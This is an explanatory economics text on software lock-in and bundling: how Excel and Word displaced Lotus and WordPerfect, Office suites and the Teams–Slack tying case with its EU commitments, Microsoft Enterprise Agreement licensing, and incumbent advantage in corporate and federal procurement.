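Liebowitz and Margolis make a different objection in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*. They argue that a larger network should make a product more valuable and so raise its price, but the average price vendors received for a spreadsheet fell by more than 80% between 1988 and 1997. Competition could have caused that fall even with strong network effects, so it does not refute the two studies. The studies make it fairly clear that buyers would pay more for compatibility with Lotus. They do not estimate what it would have cost a company to leave Lotus, because costs like the finance department's $24,000 bill can't be inferred from spreadsheet prices.

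### Lotus and WordPerfect miss Windows

Excel came out for the Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in late 1987. Few people used Windows until Microsoft released version 3.0 in May 1990 and shipped more than a million copies in four months. Neither Lotus nor WordPerfect had a Windows version of its main product at the time.

Zachary (1990), in *Windows Tips Software Firms' Power Balance*, spoke to some Lotus and WordPerfect customers in September 1990. One manager at a public power agency had refused to see Lotus salespeople because the company had no Windows applications to sell. Most customers were more patient because they did not want to abandon such widely used products, but Price Waterhouse's head of technology warned that the firm would eventually change vendors if Windows versions did not appear. Both companies promised Windows versions for the first half of 1991 but delivered them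 late, and WordPerfect's first version was slow and unreliable.

Lotus had concentrated on DOS and OS/2 instead of Windows. According to Joel Spolsky, who worked on Excel in the early 1990s and is quoted by Isegoria, Lotus spent 18 months fitting a new version of 1-2-3 into the 640 kilobytes of memory available to DOS programs. It also wrote a version for OS/2, which Microsoft and IBM had both promoted as the successor to DOS. The eventual Windows version was largely a translation of the DOS program.

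The table's 1988 figures are from Liebowitz, as reported in Low End Mac's *The Rise of the Microsoft Monopoly*. The 1991 figures are from *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018), and the 1995 figure is from Dataquest's *Worldwide Office Suite Market Grew 57 Percent in 1995* (1996).

| Year | Market | Leading rival | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Spreadsheets, by units | Lotus, nearly 70% | About 10% |
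| 1991 | Spreadsheets, by revenue | Lotus, 66% | 19% |
| 1991 | Word processors, by revenue | WordPerfect, 48% | 23% |
| 1995 | Office suites | All rivals together, 10.6% | 89.4% |

The last row covers a different product because by 1995 most buyers were choosing a suite that contained both a spreadsheet and a word processor. The 1991 totals also obscure the fact that Word already led among Windows word processors. Its Windows version brought in 15% of all word-processor revenue, compared with 9% for WordPerfect's. WordPerfect still led overall because DOS programs brought in 60% of the revenue.

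### How Excel made it easier to leave Lotus

Microsoft had to persuade people who already owned Lotus 1-2-3 to switch to Excel. Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter III*, on the blog Joel on Software, lists seven obstacles to switching, such as converting old spreadsheets, rewriting macros and learning new commands. If each obstacle stops half of the people who reach it, about 8 out of 1,000 get past all seven, and removing any one obstacle doubles that number.

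Microsoft worked on all seven. It made Excel able to open 1-2-3 files, run 1-2-3 macros and accept Lotus keystrokes. People who did not own Windows got a limited copy free with Excel, and 1-2-3 users could buy Excel at a discount, known as a competitive upgrade. With this discount, Microsoft paid part of the customer's switching cost, as the theory of introductory discounts predicts.

Spolsky gives the most credit for Excel's growth to a feature that made it easier to go back to Lotus. Excel 4.0, released in 1992, was the first version that could easily save files in the Lotus format. Until then, an Excel user whose colleagues used 1-2-3 could read their spreadsheets but could not send back files that those colleagues could open. This is an insider's recollection, and Windows 3.1 appeared in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in Excel's sales came from the new feature.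 His account is plausible, though, because saving files in the Lotus format addressed the network effect as well as the switching cost, whereas reading them reduced only the switching cost.

Lotus tried to stop competitors from copying the commands in its 1-2-3 spreadsheet. It won copyright suits against two makers of cheaper imitations and forced Borland, the maker of the Quattro spreadsheet, to remove a feature that ran Lotus macros. An appeals court later ruled that copyright did not protect the Lotus menu commands. By the time the Supreme Court split evenly in 1996 and left that ruling in place, 1-2-3 had already lost to Excel.

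Lotus was slower to compete on price. *Major Markets* shows that Lotus charged about as much as Microsoft until 1996, well after Excel had overtaken it. Lotus may have kept its price high to profit from locked-in customers, as Farrell and Klemperer describe, or it may have expected its next version to catch up.

### The better product, or control of Windows?

Liebowitz and Margolis think Excel won because it was better. They collected ten years of magazine reviews and found that Lotus 1-2-3 came first in only one comparison. Since the two programs were priced similarly, they argue, customers had good reason to leave 1-2-3. Excel had also beaten its rivals on the Macintosh, where Microsoft did not control the operating system.

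The opposing view is that Microsoft used Windows to win the market for applications. *How Excel Beat Lotus 1-2-3 and VisiCalc* (Future of Capitalism, 2014) quotes an account in which Microsoft had no leading product in any category, so it bundled its programs, sold them to senior management and took advantage of its operating system. WordPerfect complained that Microsoft was slow to share the specifications needed to write for Windows. Novell, which bought WordPerfect in 1994, sued Microsoft in 2004 for withdrawing support for certain Windows 95 interfaces, and lost. That suit concerned events after Word had taken the lead on Windows.

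Personal finance software suggests that owning Windows was not enough for Microsoft to win an application market. Microsoft released Money in 1991 and from 1992 sold it for less than competing products, but Intuit's Quicken held between 70% and 80% of the Windows market in the early 1990s. Unlike Lotus and WordPerfect, Intuit had a Windows version as early as Microsoft did. Samna, a small company, released a word processor for Windows before Microsoft did, so outside developers could write for the system if they chose to. However, people seldom exchange personal finance files, so Quicken's success is weaker evidence about products with strong network effects.

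Quality does not easily explain the timing, though. *PC Magazine* wrote in November 1987 that Excel made 1-2-3 "look like a rough draft", but Lotus still took about two-thirds of spreadsheet revenue four years later. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers sensibly waited for Lotus to catch up and gave up only after two disappointing versions. For many users, Excel was also not yet the better choice, because it was slow and needed an expensive PC. In tests by *Personal Computing* in 1988, it came last by a wide margin in five of seven speed comparisons.

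Those are good reasons not to switch, but the first of them is an effect of switching costs. Liebowitz and Margolis can still report no lock-in because they define it narrowly, counting only cases in which customers fail to adopt a better product whose benefits exceed every cost except the cost of coordinating with each other. A customer who stays because retraining would be expensive is not locked in by that definition, but may be by the broader one used here.

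They also argue that network effects should have made Excel's share grow faster once it passed some critical level, but they found a fairly steady gain of about eight percentage points a year. Spolsky, by contrast, remembers a sudden reversal. In the table, Excel's share appears to grow slowly before 1991 and faster afterwards, but some of the figures are shares of units and others are shares of revenue, so they can't establish which account is right.

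On this evidence, owning Windows could not make up for a bad product. It still helped, because Microsoft profited from Windows itself and so had more reason than Lotus to write applications for it before its success was certain. By the time Windows succeeded, Microsoft had spent years improving Excel for it.

### Why a change of platform loosens lock-in

Lotus and WordPerfect had risen through an earlier change of this kind. According to smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 85*, WordStar was the leading word processor on CP/M machines, and WordPerfect overtook it once DOS had replaced CP/M. Lotus's spreadsheet, 1-2-3, displaced VisiCalc soon after the IBM PC came out.

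A new platform matters because customers must pay much of the switching cost even if they keep their old supplier. Here are some invented costs for one user of 1-2-3 on DOS:

| | Move to 1-2-3 for Windows | Move to Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $100 | $250 |
| Learning | $200 | $250 |
| Converting files and macros | $50 | $150 |
| **Total** | **$350** | **$650** |

If the company is content with DOS, staying with Lotus costs nothing, so Excel must be worth $650 more per user to justify a move. Once the company decides it wants a Windows spreadsheet, it will spend $350 per user even if it stays with Lotus, so Excel has to be worth only $300 more. If Microsoft cuts its price by $100 and a better converter saves another $100, the gap falls to $100. Lotus's Windows spreadsheet was also not yet available in 1990, so customers who chose it had to wait.

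Price data from the period fit this explanation. In their 1993 working paper, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer estimated that a Lotus spreadsheet commanded a premium of $272 on DOS but only $65 on other platforms. Most of that premium did not carry over to the new system.

Windows could also run DOS programs, so customers did not all have to move at once. An incumbent that is ready for a new platform can keep its customers, as Intuit did when its users moved to Windows. Microsoft released Office 95 at the same time as Windows 95 and gained market share, while its competitors were slow to bring out new versions.

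### Why a published standard did not free the format

In the 2000s competitors and some governments tried to weaken Microsoft's hold by promoting an open file format. At the time, Office saved files in formats that only Microsoft controlled, and other firms had to work out much of their structure by trial and error. OpenDocument was a published alternative that anyone could use, based on the format of the free OpenOffice suite. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved it in 2006. Massachusetts had already announced that state agencies would have to save their documents in open formats.

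Microsoft responded by publishing its own format, Office Open XML, with the file extensions .docx, .xlsx and .pptx. ISO's members voted it down in 2007 and approved a revised version in 2008. Opponents complained that ISO already had a document standard, and that nobody could properly review about 6,000 pages in the few months available. The draft included a setting for spacing text as Word 95 did, but did not explain how Word 95 did it. The format also preserved an error that treats 1900 as a leap year. Excel had copied the error from 1-2-3 so that dates in Lotus files would come out the same.

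Microsoft argued in its defence that companies had billions of old Office documents and needed a format that could represent everything in them. This was a fair point, since the first version of OpenDocument did not define how spreadsheet formulas should work.

Publishing the format helped competitors. Google Docs and LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice, can both open Word files, and simple documents usually look right. But people compare a converted document with how it looks in Word. Another program can follow the standard and still break a line in a different place, which may push a signature onto the next page of a contract. ISO approved two variants of the format, a strict one and a transitional one that keeps many old features. Office saves in the transitional variant by default, so competitors have to support the old features too.

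Microsoft added support for the OpenDocument format to Office in 2009, but at first Excel dropped the formulas when it opened OpenOffice spreadsheets and kept only their results. Few users had a reason to change Office's default file format anyway, since their customers and suppliers expected Word and Excel files.

The ISO standard does not cover Excel's macro language, and the macros rely on Excel's own functions. If the finance department from 1991 wanted to leave Excel today, another program would open its workbooks and show most of the same numbers, but staff would have to test every macro and rewrite the ones that failed.

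## Bundling: selling a suite to keep out single products

Microsoft sold Word and Excel together in Office but kept selling each one separately, which economists call mixed bundling. Selling only the package is called pure bundling, or tying.

A company may bundle to earn more from buyers with different tastes, to make entry harder for a rival with only one product, or to stop a companion product from growing into a competitor. One bundle can serve all three purposes, so it is hard to infer a company's motive from the bundling alone.

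### Evening out what buyers will pay

Suppose an accountant would pay $90 for a spreadsheet and $30 for a word processor, and a lawyer would pay the reverse. If the seller prices the programs separately, its best price is $90 each, which sells one program to each customer and earns $180. Both customers would pay $120 for the pair, so a bundle at that price earns $240.

Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed in 1999 that this effect grows with the size of the bundle, as long as an extra copy costs almost nothing. If 100 products are each worth a random amount between $0 and $1 to each buyer, a seller who prices them separately earns at most $25 per potential buyer. The whole set is worth close to $50 to nearly everyone, because high and low values average out. Selling it for about $44 brings in about $43 per potential buyer.

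This explanation does not involve a rival, and bundling can leave buyers better or worse off. According to *Economic Theories of Bundling and their Policy Implications in Abuse Cases* (Kühn, Stillman and Caffarra, 2004), when a monopolist bundles, people who want only one product tend to pay more, and people with a moderate interest in both pay less. If several firms sell the same range of products, bundling can make them compete harder on price.

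### Shutting out a rival

A monopolist that ties a second product to its monopoly product may take so many customers from rivals that they can't cover their fixed costs, so they leave the second market or never enter it. Courts used to worry that tying could extend a monopoly to a second product, but critics replied that a monopolist had nothing to gain from this because it could already collect its profit through the price of the first product. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, pointed out that the critics' models assumed a competitive second market with constant returns to scale, where a tie could not change who competed.

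Tying also commits the incumbent to compete harder on price. Suppose it earns $30 a month from each customer on an office suite and $5 on a chat program. If it sells them separately, it loses $5 a month when a customer chooses another firm's chat program. If it sells them only together, it loses $35 a month when a customer rejects the package, so it has more reason to cut its price. A rival that foresees this may decide not to enter the market.

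The strategy backfires if the rival enters anyway, because the incumbent has committed itself to a price war. Buyers then benefit from the lower prices, so Kühn and colleagues doubt that Whinston's model is a good basis for antitrust action. In the model, the monopolist also has no reason to tie products that everyone uses together in fixed proportions, because it can take its whole profit through the product it already controls.

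### Nalebuff's example

Nalebuff (2004) argues in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* that bundling is particularly good at keeping out a rival with only one product. In a simple version of the argument, an incumbent sells products A and B. Each buyer's value for A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The same is true of B, and the two values are independent. Copies cost nothing to make, and the profits below are per potential buyer.

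If the incumbent prices the products separately at *p*, a share 1 − *p* of buyers takes each one. The profit on each is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 0.50, where each product earns 0.25 and the two together earn 0.50.

If the incumbent sells only a bundle at price *x*, people buy when their values for the two products add up to at least *x*. For prices up to 1, the share who decline is *x*²/2, so the profit is *x*(1 − *x*²/2). The most profitable price is about 0.82, at which two-thirds of people buy and the incumbent earns 0.54. Bundling therefore adds only about 9% to its profit by evening out buyers' values.

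Now an entrant offers an exact copy of B, and the incumbent keeps its prices the same. If the incumbent sells A and B separately, the entrant charges just under 0.50 and takes every buyer of B. If the incumbent sells them as a bundle, the entrant attracts only people who value B at more than its price *p* and value A at less than *x* − *p*, the extra cost of buying the bundle instead. The entrant's profit is then *p*(1 − *p*)(*x* − *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.30.

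| | Separate prices | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's price | 0.50 each | 0.82 for both |
| Incumbent's profit without entry | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Entrant's best price | Just under 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Entrant's profit, before the cost of entry | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Incumbent's profit after entry | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Suppose entry costs 0.12. The entrant would make money against separate prices but lose money against the bundle, so the bundle keeps it out. The incumbent could also deter entry with low separate prices, but if it did not know which product the entrant would copy, it would have to charge about 0.14 for each and would earn only 0.24. With the bundle it earns 0.54, more than it earned before any rival appeared. The incumbent gives up no profit to deter entry, because it would charge 0.82 for the bundle even without the threat of a rival.

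### Where the result fails

The example depends on the incumbent keeping its prices fixed after entry. If both firms can change their prices, two sellers of identical copies of B will undercut each other until the price reaches zero. The entrant would earn nothing, so it stays out even without a bundle. If the incumbent bundles, prices settle at about 0.61 for the pair and 0.24 for the entrant's B. The entrant then earns about 0.07, so bundling makes entry slightly more attractive.

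Kühn and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier version of Nalebuff's argument and thought it more realistic that prices would respond. They had advised a trade association that intervened against Microsoft in a European case about its media player, so they were not inclined to defend Microsoft's bundling. Still, a large software company may not want to respond to one small rival by cutting its price for every customer, for the reasons that make a large incumbent a "fat cat". In that case, fixed prices are a reasonable approximation, at least for a while.

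A much better product also defeats the bundle, though a copy or a small improvement does not. If the entrant's B is worth 0.20 more than the incumbent's to every buyer, the entrant can charge just under 0.20 and sell to everyone, including people who already have the bundle. That covers its entry cost of 0.12.

The effect of bundling also depends on whether the same people like both products. If each buyer values A and B equally, the best bundle price is 1 and the incumbent earns 0.50, the same as with separate prices, but the entrant's best profit drops to 0.125. If instead buyers who value A more value B correspondingly less, the bundle is worth 1 to everyone and earns the incumbent 1.00, while the entrant can still earn 0.25. Bundling is therefore more effective at keeping the entrant out when buyers' tastes for the two products are similar, even though it does less to even out how much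 different buyers will pay.

### Protecting the core product

An incumbent may also tie another product to its dominant one to protect that dominance. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) considers a rival whose product at first works alongside the incumbent's dominant product but could later help the rival replace it.

Suppose a rival can develop a browser for $100 million. The browser would earn $60 million on the incumbent's operating system and later another $60 million on the rival's own operating system, which we assume for simplicity costs nothing to build. The rival builds the browser because the $120 million in earnings exceeds the cost. But if the incumbent ties its own browser to its operating system, the rival loses the first $60 million. The remaining $60 million would not cover the cost of the browser, so the rival builds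 neither the browser nor the new operating system.

To keep its monopoly, the incumbent gives up the value that a better browser would have added to its operating system in the meantime. In a presentation for the Department of Justice, Waldman described the argument as formalising, in some sense, the government's case over Netscape.

Kühn and colleagues object that this version depends on investment costs and demand figures that nobody could realistically verify. They find the argument stronger when it relies on network effects. A tie that reduces a rival's share this year also reduces the number of programs developers write for the rival's product next year.

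### The Office suite in the 1990s

The three main vendors sold about 0.6 million suites for Windows in 1992 and 38.8 million in 1998. Their sales of separate Windows word processors fell from 6.9 million in 1993 to 2.4 million in 1998.

Nalebuff's *Competing Against Bundles* offers bundling as one reason Office beat the established leaders in each category. In its model, the products are complements, and the bundler's advantage grows with the number of products. If Lotus cuts the price of its spreadsheet, an Office customer can benefit only by giving up the whole suite and buying the other programs elsewhere too. Some of the benefit then goes to WordPerfect, even though it hasn't cut its own price. Each separate seller therefore cuts its price less than one company selling all the programs would.

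Lotus and WordPerfect reacted as this model would suggest, by becoming parts of suites. Lotus bought the word processor Ami Pro and had a Windows suite by late 1992. Novell, WordPerfect's new owner, bought the Quattro Pro spreadsheet in 1994 to put together another suite, which Corel later took over. Reviewers preferred Office, whose 1994 version let people place an Excel spreadsheet inside a Word document from the toolbar. But when the Lotus and Corel suites began to sell in 1996, Microsoft started a price war.

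Gandal and colleagues estimated what buyers wanted and then simulated the 1995 market with and without Office. In both simulations Lotus sold only a spreadsheet and WordPerfect only a word processor.

| | Microsoft sells only separate programs | Microsoft also sells Office |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Word | $109.60 | $113.60 |
| Price of Excel | $123.10 | $126.50 |
| Price of Office | – | $246.10 |
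| Microsoft's profit per potential customer | $2.90 | $5.20 |
| Buyers' gain per potential customer | $4.50 | $6.10 |
| WordPerfect's profit per potential customer | $0.80 | $0.52 |
| Lotus's profit per potential customer | $0.60 | $0.38 |

The rivals lose about a third of their profit, even though Office is not cheaper than Word and Excel bought separately. Buyers choose Office because its extra software and the links between its programs make it worth about $23 more to them than the two programs on their own.

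In *Tied and True Exclusion*, Nalebuff (2005) proposes a test for such cases. A bundle excludes rivals unfairly if the extra charge for adding product B is less than the seller's long-run cost per copy of B. In the simulation, someone who already wants Word pays another $132.50 to get Office, which is more than the estimated $112.50 a copy that Excel costs Microsoft, so Office passes the test. Lotus, with estimated costs of $86.40, could have matched the $132.50 charge.

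Gandal and colleagues also found that people who valued spreadsheets highly tended to value word processors highly, with a correlation of 0.46. This rules out the simple story of the accountant and the lawyer. The suite was profitable instead because the correlation meant more people wanted both programs enough to pay for them. This mattered because only about a quarter of potential customers bought anything in the simulations.

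The study has only 62 data points, and most of its estimates are not statistically significant. It also assumes that Lotus and WordPerfect stay in the market, so it cannot show whether bundling would have driven them out. It does suggest that Office could take sales from both even without offering a discount they could not match.

### Teams against Slack

Slack, launched in 2014, is a chat program that sorts a company's messages into channels by project or subject. Microsoft introduced a competing program, Teams, in March 2017 and included it in Office 365 business subscriptions at no extra charge. Slack's paid plans cost several dollars per user per month, so to a company that already had Office 365, Slack had to be worth at least that much more than Teams.

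Slack reported more than 10 million daily users in January 2019 and 12 million that October. Microsoft reported 13 million for Teams in July 2019, 20 million in November and 75 million in April 2020, after the pandemic closed offices. The two companies counted users differently, but Teams had clearly caught up before the pandemic.

In a July 2020 complaint to the European Commission, Slack accused Microsoft of tying Teams to Office, installing it for millions of people without letting them remove it, and hiding its true cost. Slack also said that its own product threatened Microsoft's hold on business email, a claim close to Carlton and Waldman's argument. A company that did most of its work in Slack might care less about Outlook, and then perhaps less about the rest of Office. Microsoft replied that people wanted chat and video calls in one product and that Slack had suffered because it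 lacked video conferencing.

The user numbers are not enough to settle the dispute. Some of Teams' growth came from customers Microsoft was moving over from its older program, Skype for Business. Zoom, which sold video calls without an office suite, reported 300 million daily meeting participants in April 2020 (counting a person once for each meeting). So a single product could evidently still succeed if enough people thought it was much better than what they already had.

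Slack survived too. Its revenue grew by 43% in the year to January 2021, and Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, agreed in December 2020 to buy it for about $27.7 billion. Slack might have grown faster if Microsoft had charged separately for Teams, but there is no way to test this. The sale resembles that of WordPerfect, which became part of a larger company's suite after struggling against Office.

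### The European commitments

The Commission opened its investigation in July 2023, three years after Slack's complaint. Alfaview, a German video-conferencing company, had also complained. According to Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?*, the Commission's preliminary view was that Microsoft had abused a dominant position since at least April 2019 by tying Teams to its online versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook.

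Microsoft began to sell some suites without Teams at a lower price, but the Commission considered this insufficient. Mondaq's *Microsoft's commitments on its Teams tool accepted by European Commission* puts the possible fine at up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Microsoft offered commitments in May 2025 and improved them after competitors and customers commented. The Commission made them binding on 12 September and did not impose a fine.

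Microsoft must now do the following in the European Economic Area:

- Sell versions of Office 365 and Microsoft 365 without Teams at a lower price, and give existing customers repeated opportunities to switch to them.
- Make the price difference for some suites 50% larger than it had first proposed, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* explains. If the first proposal put the gap at €4 a month, for example, it would now be €6.
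- Show the version without Teams wherever its website advertises the version with it.
- Let competing products work with Microsoft's software for important functions, and publish the information that developers need for this.
- Let customers export their Teams messages for use in a rival product.

The commitments last seven years, except those on interoperability and moving data, which last ten, according to Linux Adictos' *Brussels accepts Microsoft's commitments to allow competition with Teams*.

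The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) also barred Microsoft from offering a larger discount on suites with Teams than on suites without it. Without this rule, Microsoft could publish a wide gap between the two in its price list and then remove it through discounts negotiated with large customers.

Suppose a suite costs €30 with Teams and €26 without, and Slack costs €7. A company that drops Teams and buys Slack pays €33, or €3 more than before. If the suite were sold only with Teams, the company would pay €37, or €7 more. The commitments therefore reduce the extra cost of choosing Slack by the amount of the price difference but do not eliminate it.

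Microsoft extended the new prices to the rest of the world from 1 November 2025. The Commission described this as Microsoft's own decision, so the company could presumably reverse it outside Europe. For one suite for frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings* lists a price difference of €1.00 ($1.07), which would cover only a small part of a Slack subscription.

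Europe.Table's *Microsoft makes concessions* (2025) reports that Slack and Alfaview saw the decision as strengthening fair competition. There appear to be no public figures on how many customers have given up Teams since then. By late 2026 the new prices had been in force for about a year, but many companies had used Teams for much longer. They had trained their staff to use it and stored years of messages and meeting recordings in it. The right to export messages lowers one of those switching costs but does little about the network effect, since a company's clients and suppliers will continue to send Teams invitations. Like the 1994 decree on Windows licences, the commitments came after Microsoft had built its installed base.

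### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft has presented Teams as part of Office rather than a separate product that it gives away. By this account, customers pay less for the suite than they would for separate programs, the programs work better together, and IT departments can protect them all with one set of accounts and security rules.

The claim about price is true for a company that would otherwise have bought both Office and Slack, but Teams may not have been free. Nalebuff gives the example of a $100 operating system and a $1 media player that every buyer of the operating system also wants. The seller can give the player away and raise the operating system's price to $101. Customers still pay $101 in total, so the seller loses nothing, but a rival that sells only players cannot match a price of zero. Customers may suffer later if the lack of rivals leads to higher prices or slower improvement.

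Microsoft's prices are consistent with this. In August 2021 the company announced that Office 365 E3, one of its main business subscriptions, would go from $20 to $23 per user per month, and it cited features added over the previous decade, including Teams. But Microsoft had also added many other features, and one can't tell how much of the $3 increase paid for Teams without knowing what Office would have cost if Teams had never existed.

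The test from *Tied and True Exclusion* gives a rather awkward answer here. While Microsoft sold no suite without Teams, the extra charge for Teams was effectively zero, which is below any positive cost of supplying it. Now there is an extra charge, but serving one more chat user probably costs very little. Even a small price difference might pass the test and still leave Slack at a large disadvantage. (Copilot raises a similar problem when Microsoft adds AI features to the same suites.)

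The estimates for the 1990s suggest that buyers valued programs that worked together. Kühn and colleagues would accept this as a defence of bundling only if the dominant firm proved that the benefit required the bundle. Microsoft could have connected Teams closely to Word and Outlook and still charged for it separately. It now sells the suites with and without Teams, so separate pricing was feasible.

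The security argument is stronger, because each additional supplier adds another place where confidential messages can leak and another contract for the IT department to check. But staff can sign in to Slack with their Microsoft accounts, so a company can get much of the benefit of a single set of accounts without using Teams.

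## Corporate purchasing: multi-year agreements, approved suppliers and the preference for incumbents

In a large organisation, the people who want a new program rarely have the authority to buy it. Finance, security, legal and purchasing staff all have to agree, and they have less work if the organisation already uses the supplier. An incumbent therefore has an advantage even when its product would be easy to replace.

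### From budget to renewal

The order of the steps varies, and buyers skip some of them for small purchases. Many organisations require a tender for purchases above a certain sum. A tender is a formal competition in which suppliers bid to meet a written specification.

| Step | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Last year's spending is already in the plan | A department must ask for new money, often months ahead |
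| Security review | Staff update an earlier review | Supplier answers long questionnaires and pays for outside audits |
| Legal terms | A new order falls under the existing contract | Lawyers negotiate liability, data protection and termination |
| Approved-supplier list | Already on it | Supplier proves its finances and insurance, then waits |
| Tender | Knows the customer's systems | Must learn them, and may have conversion costs added to its bid |
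| Renewal | Often continues unless somebody objects | Must win over the customer well before the old contract ends |

Much of the work of checking a new supplier costs the same however small the purchase is. If the checks take $30,000 of staff time, and the new product costs $5 per user per month against the incumbent's $6, a company with 1,000 users would save $12,000 a year and recover the cost of the checks in two and a half years. A department with 100 users would need 25 years. Neither figure includes the cost of moving files to the new product.

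In a tender, a newcomer may offer the lowest price and still cost the buyer more once switching is included. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990) describes how US federal agencies dealt with this when they bought mainframes. An agency typically estimated the cost of converting its software and added that to the newcomer's bid. If the incumbent bid $1,000,000, the newcomer bid $900,000 and conversion would cost $150,000, the incumbent won, which saved the taxpayer $50,000. But an incumbent that expected the adjustment could raise its bid to just under $1,050,000 and still win.

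In the late 1970s, federal agencies complained that the General Services Administration, which supervised their purchases, was ignoring conversion costs. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1989) weighed the cost of unnecessary switches against the benefit of more competitive bidding and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

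### Microsoft's Enterprise Agreement

Many large customers buy from Microsoft under an Enterprise Agreement. It runs for three years and requires at least 500 users or devices, or 250 in the public sector, according to Microsoft's *Enterprise Agreement Program Guide* (2025). A customer can order further Microsoft products at any time during the term, so buying a new Microsoft product skips many of the steps needed to buy from a new supplier.

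A customer that licenses Windows or Office for its own computers under Microsoft's Enterprise Agreement must cover the whole organisation. If it gives half its staff a cheaper word processor, it still pays for Office for all of them. Customers that buy only cloud services do not have to cover everyone, but they must keep at least 500 subscriptions.

In an annual process called the true-up, the customer counts the users and devices it has added and pays for them at prices agreed in advance. Under the standard agreement, the customer can't reduce the count until the term ends. A company that signs for 5,000 licences and grows to 5,300 pays for the extra 300, but if it shrinks to 4,700, it still pays for 5,000 for the rest of the term. Microsoft also offers a subscription version that lets customers lower the count each year.

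The standard agreement includes Software Assurance, which gives the customer new versions as they come out. After three years the customer owns its licences permanently, so when it renews it pays only for Software Assurance. If a licence cost $300 and Software Assurance cost $75 a year (invented prices), the first term would cost $525 and the second $225. A customer that thinks $225 is too much can stop paying and keep using the version it has.

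Subscribers lose the right to run the software when they stop paying, unless they buy permanent licences when they leave. A subscription agreement is therefore more flexible during the contract but puts the customer in a weaker position at the end of it. The customer must either renew or have a replacement working on the day the contract ends, whereas a company that owns its licences can put off the decision for years by running old software.

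### Why dropping one product saves less than its list price

Microsoft gives additional discounts to customers that buy a group of its main products together. Here are some invented monthly prices for a company with 3,000 users, which is considering a rival's security product:

| Per user per month | All three products | Without the security product |
|---|---|---|
| Office programs | $30.00 | $30.00 |
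| Device management | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Security | $8.00 | – |
| Total list price | $48.00 | $40.00 |
| Discount | 15% | 8% |
| **Price paid** | **$40.80** | **$36.80** |

Dropping the security product saves $4 per user a month, half its list price, because the company loses part of its discount on everything else. A rival therefore has to charge less than $4 to win on price. One that charges $6, 25% below the list price, would add $2 per user to the monthly bill, or $72,000 a year.

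The gap is wider if the company switches before its agreement ends. If it switches a year early, it pays the rival $216,000 that year and saves nothing on the old product. Moving up to a more expensive Microsoft edition is easier, because the company can do it at any time and pays only the difference in price.

Microsoft has kept adding more expensive editions. Microsoft 365 E7, the suite above E5, went on sale to companies in May 2026, and Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* that a government version would follow in October. Kelley (2026) notes in *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that Microsoft's sales quotas reward staff for moving customers up to E5, E7 and Copilot. Microsoft has been telling customers that the Microsoft Customer Agreement will replace the Enterprise Agreement, but Kelley finds that the Enterprise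 Agreement renewal is still "the main event" for some mid-size and large companies.

### The end of automatic volume discounts

Until recently, customers also paid less per user as they grew. The Enterprise Agreement has four price levels: A for up to 2,399 users or devices, B from 2,400, C from 6,000 and D from 15,000. Microsoft (2025) announced in August that each of its online services would cost the same at every level. The change took effect on 1 November 2025 for new purchases, and applies to existing customers when they renew or add a new service. It does not apply to software that customers run on their own machines or to the US government and education price lists.

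The automatic discounts had ranged from 6% to 12%, according to Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Is Dropping EA Volume Discounts Starting in November 2025*. A customer that loses a 12% discount pays about 13.6% more. For 15,000 users on the E5 suite, which ENow Software lists at $57 per user per month in 2025, the increase is about $1.2 million a year.

Microsoft said it wanted to make prices simpler and clearer. Foley reports that customers and licensing experts did not believe this, and thought Microsoft was trying to push all but the largest customers towards other contracts and resellers. The largest customers probably lost less, because they were already negotiating better terms than the automatic discount.

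The change to one price for everyone also removed a penalty for moving some staff to another supplier. Under the old system, a company with 6,100 E5 users was at level C and got a discount of about 9%. If it moved 300 of them elsewhere, it would drop to level B and its discount would shrink to about 6%. It would then save only about $68,000 a year, although the list price of those 300 seats is $205,200 a year. With one price for everyone, it saves the full $205,200, but keeping all 6,100 seats costs about $376,000 a year more than before. Discounts that customers negotiate individually can still bring the penalty back.

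### Federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s

Greenstein's study of federal mainframes tests how much of an incumbent's advantage depends on compatibility. It used government inventories to reconstruct which office bought which computers between 1972 and 1983. The main sample has 559 purchases from the five largest vendors: IBM, Honeywell, Burroughs, Control Data and Sperry-Univac.

In a slightly different sample of federal offices that had used only one vendor, 84% of Honeywell's customers and 73% of Univac's bought from the same vendor again, compared with 56% of IBM's. IBM's figure was surprisingly low, since surveys of private companies put loyalty to IBM at about 90%. One suspected cause was Jack Brooks, a congressman widely believed to watch federal purchases from IBM more closely than those from other vendors and to favour IBM's competitors.

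Greenstein used a statistical model, a multinomial logit, to allow for differences between offices. Each vendor *j* gets a score *u* for each purchase, which depends on whether the office already had one of its systems, how old and large that system was, and what the office needed. The chance that vendor *j* wins is

**P(*j*) = exp(*u*ⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*u*) over all five vendors**

Having a system from one of the other four vendors added 2.84 to that vendor's score. For IBM it depended on the model. An IBM 360 or 370, its main product families of the period, added 1.89, while an older IBM system on its own changed the score by −0.47. The following chances assume that the five vendors are otherwise equally attractive, and leave out the age and size of the existing system:

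| What the office already had | Vendor's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No system from this vendor | 20% |
| A system from this vendor, which is not IBM | 81% |
| An IBM 360 or 370, with IBM as the vendor | 62% |
| Only an older IBM system, with IBM as the vendor | 14% |

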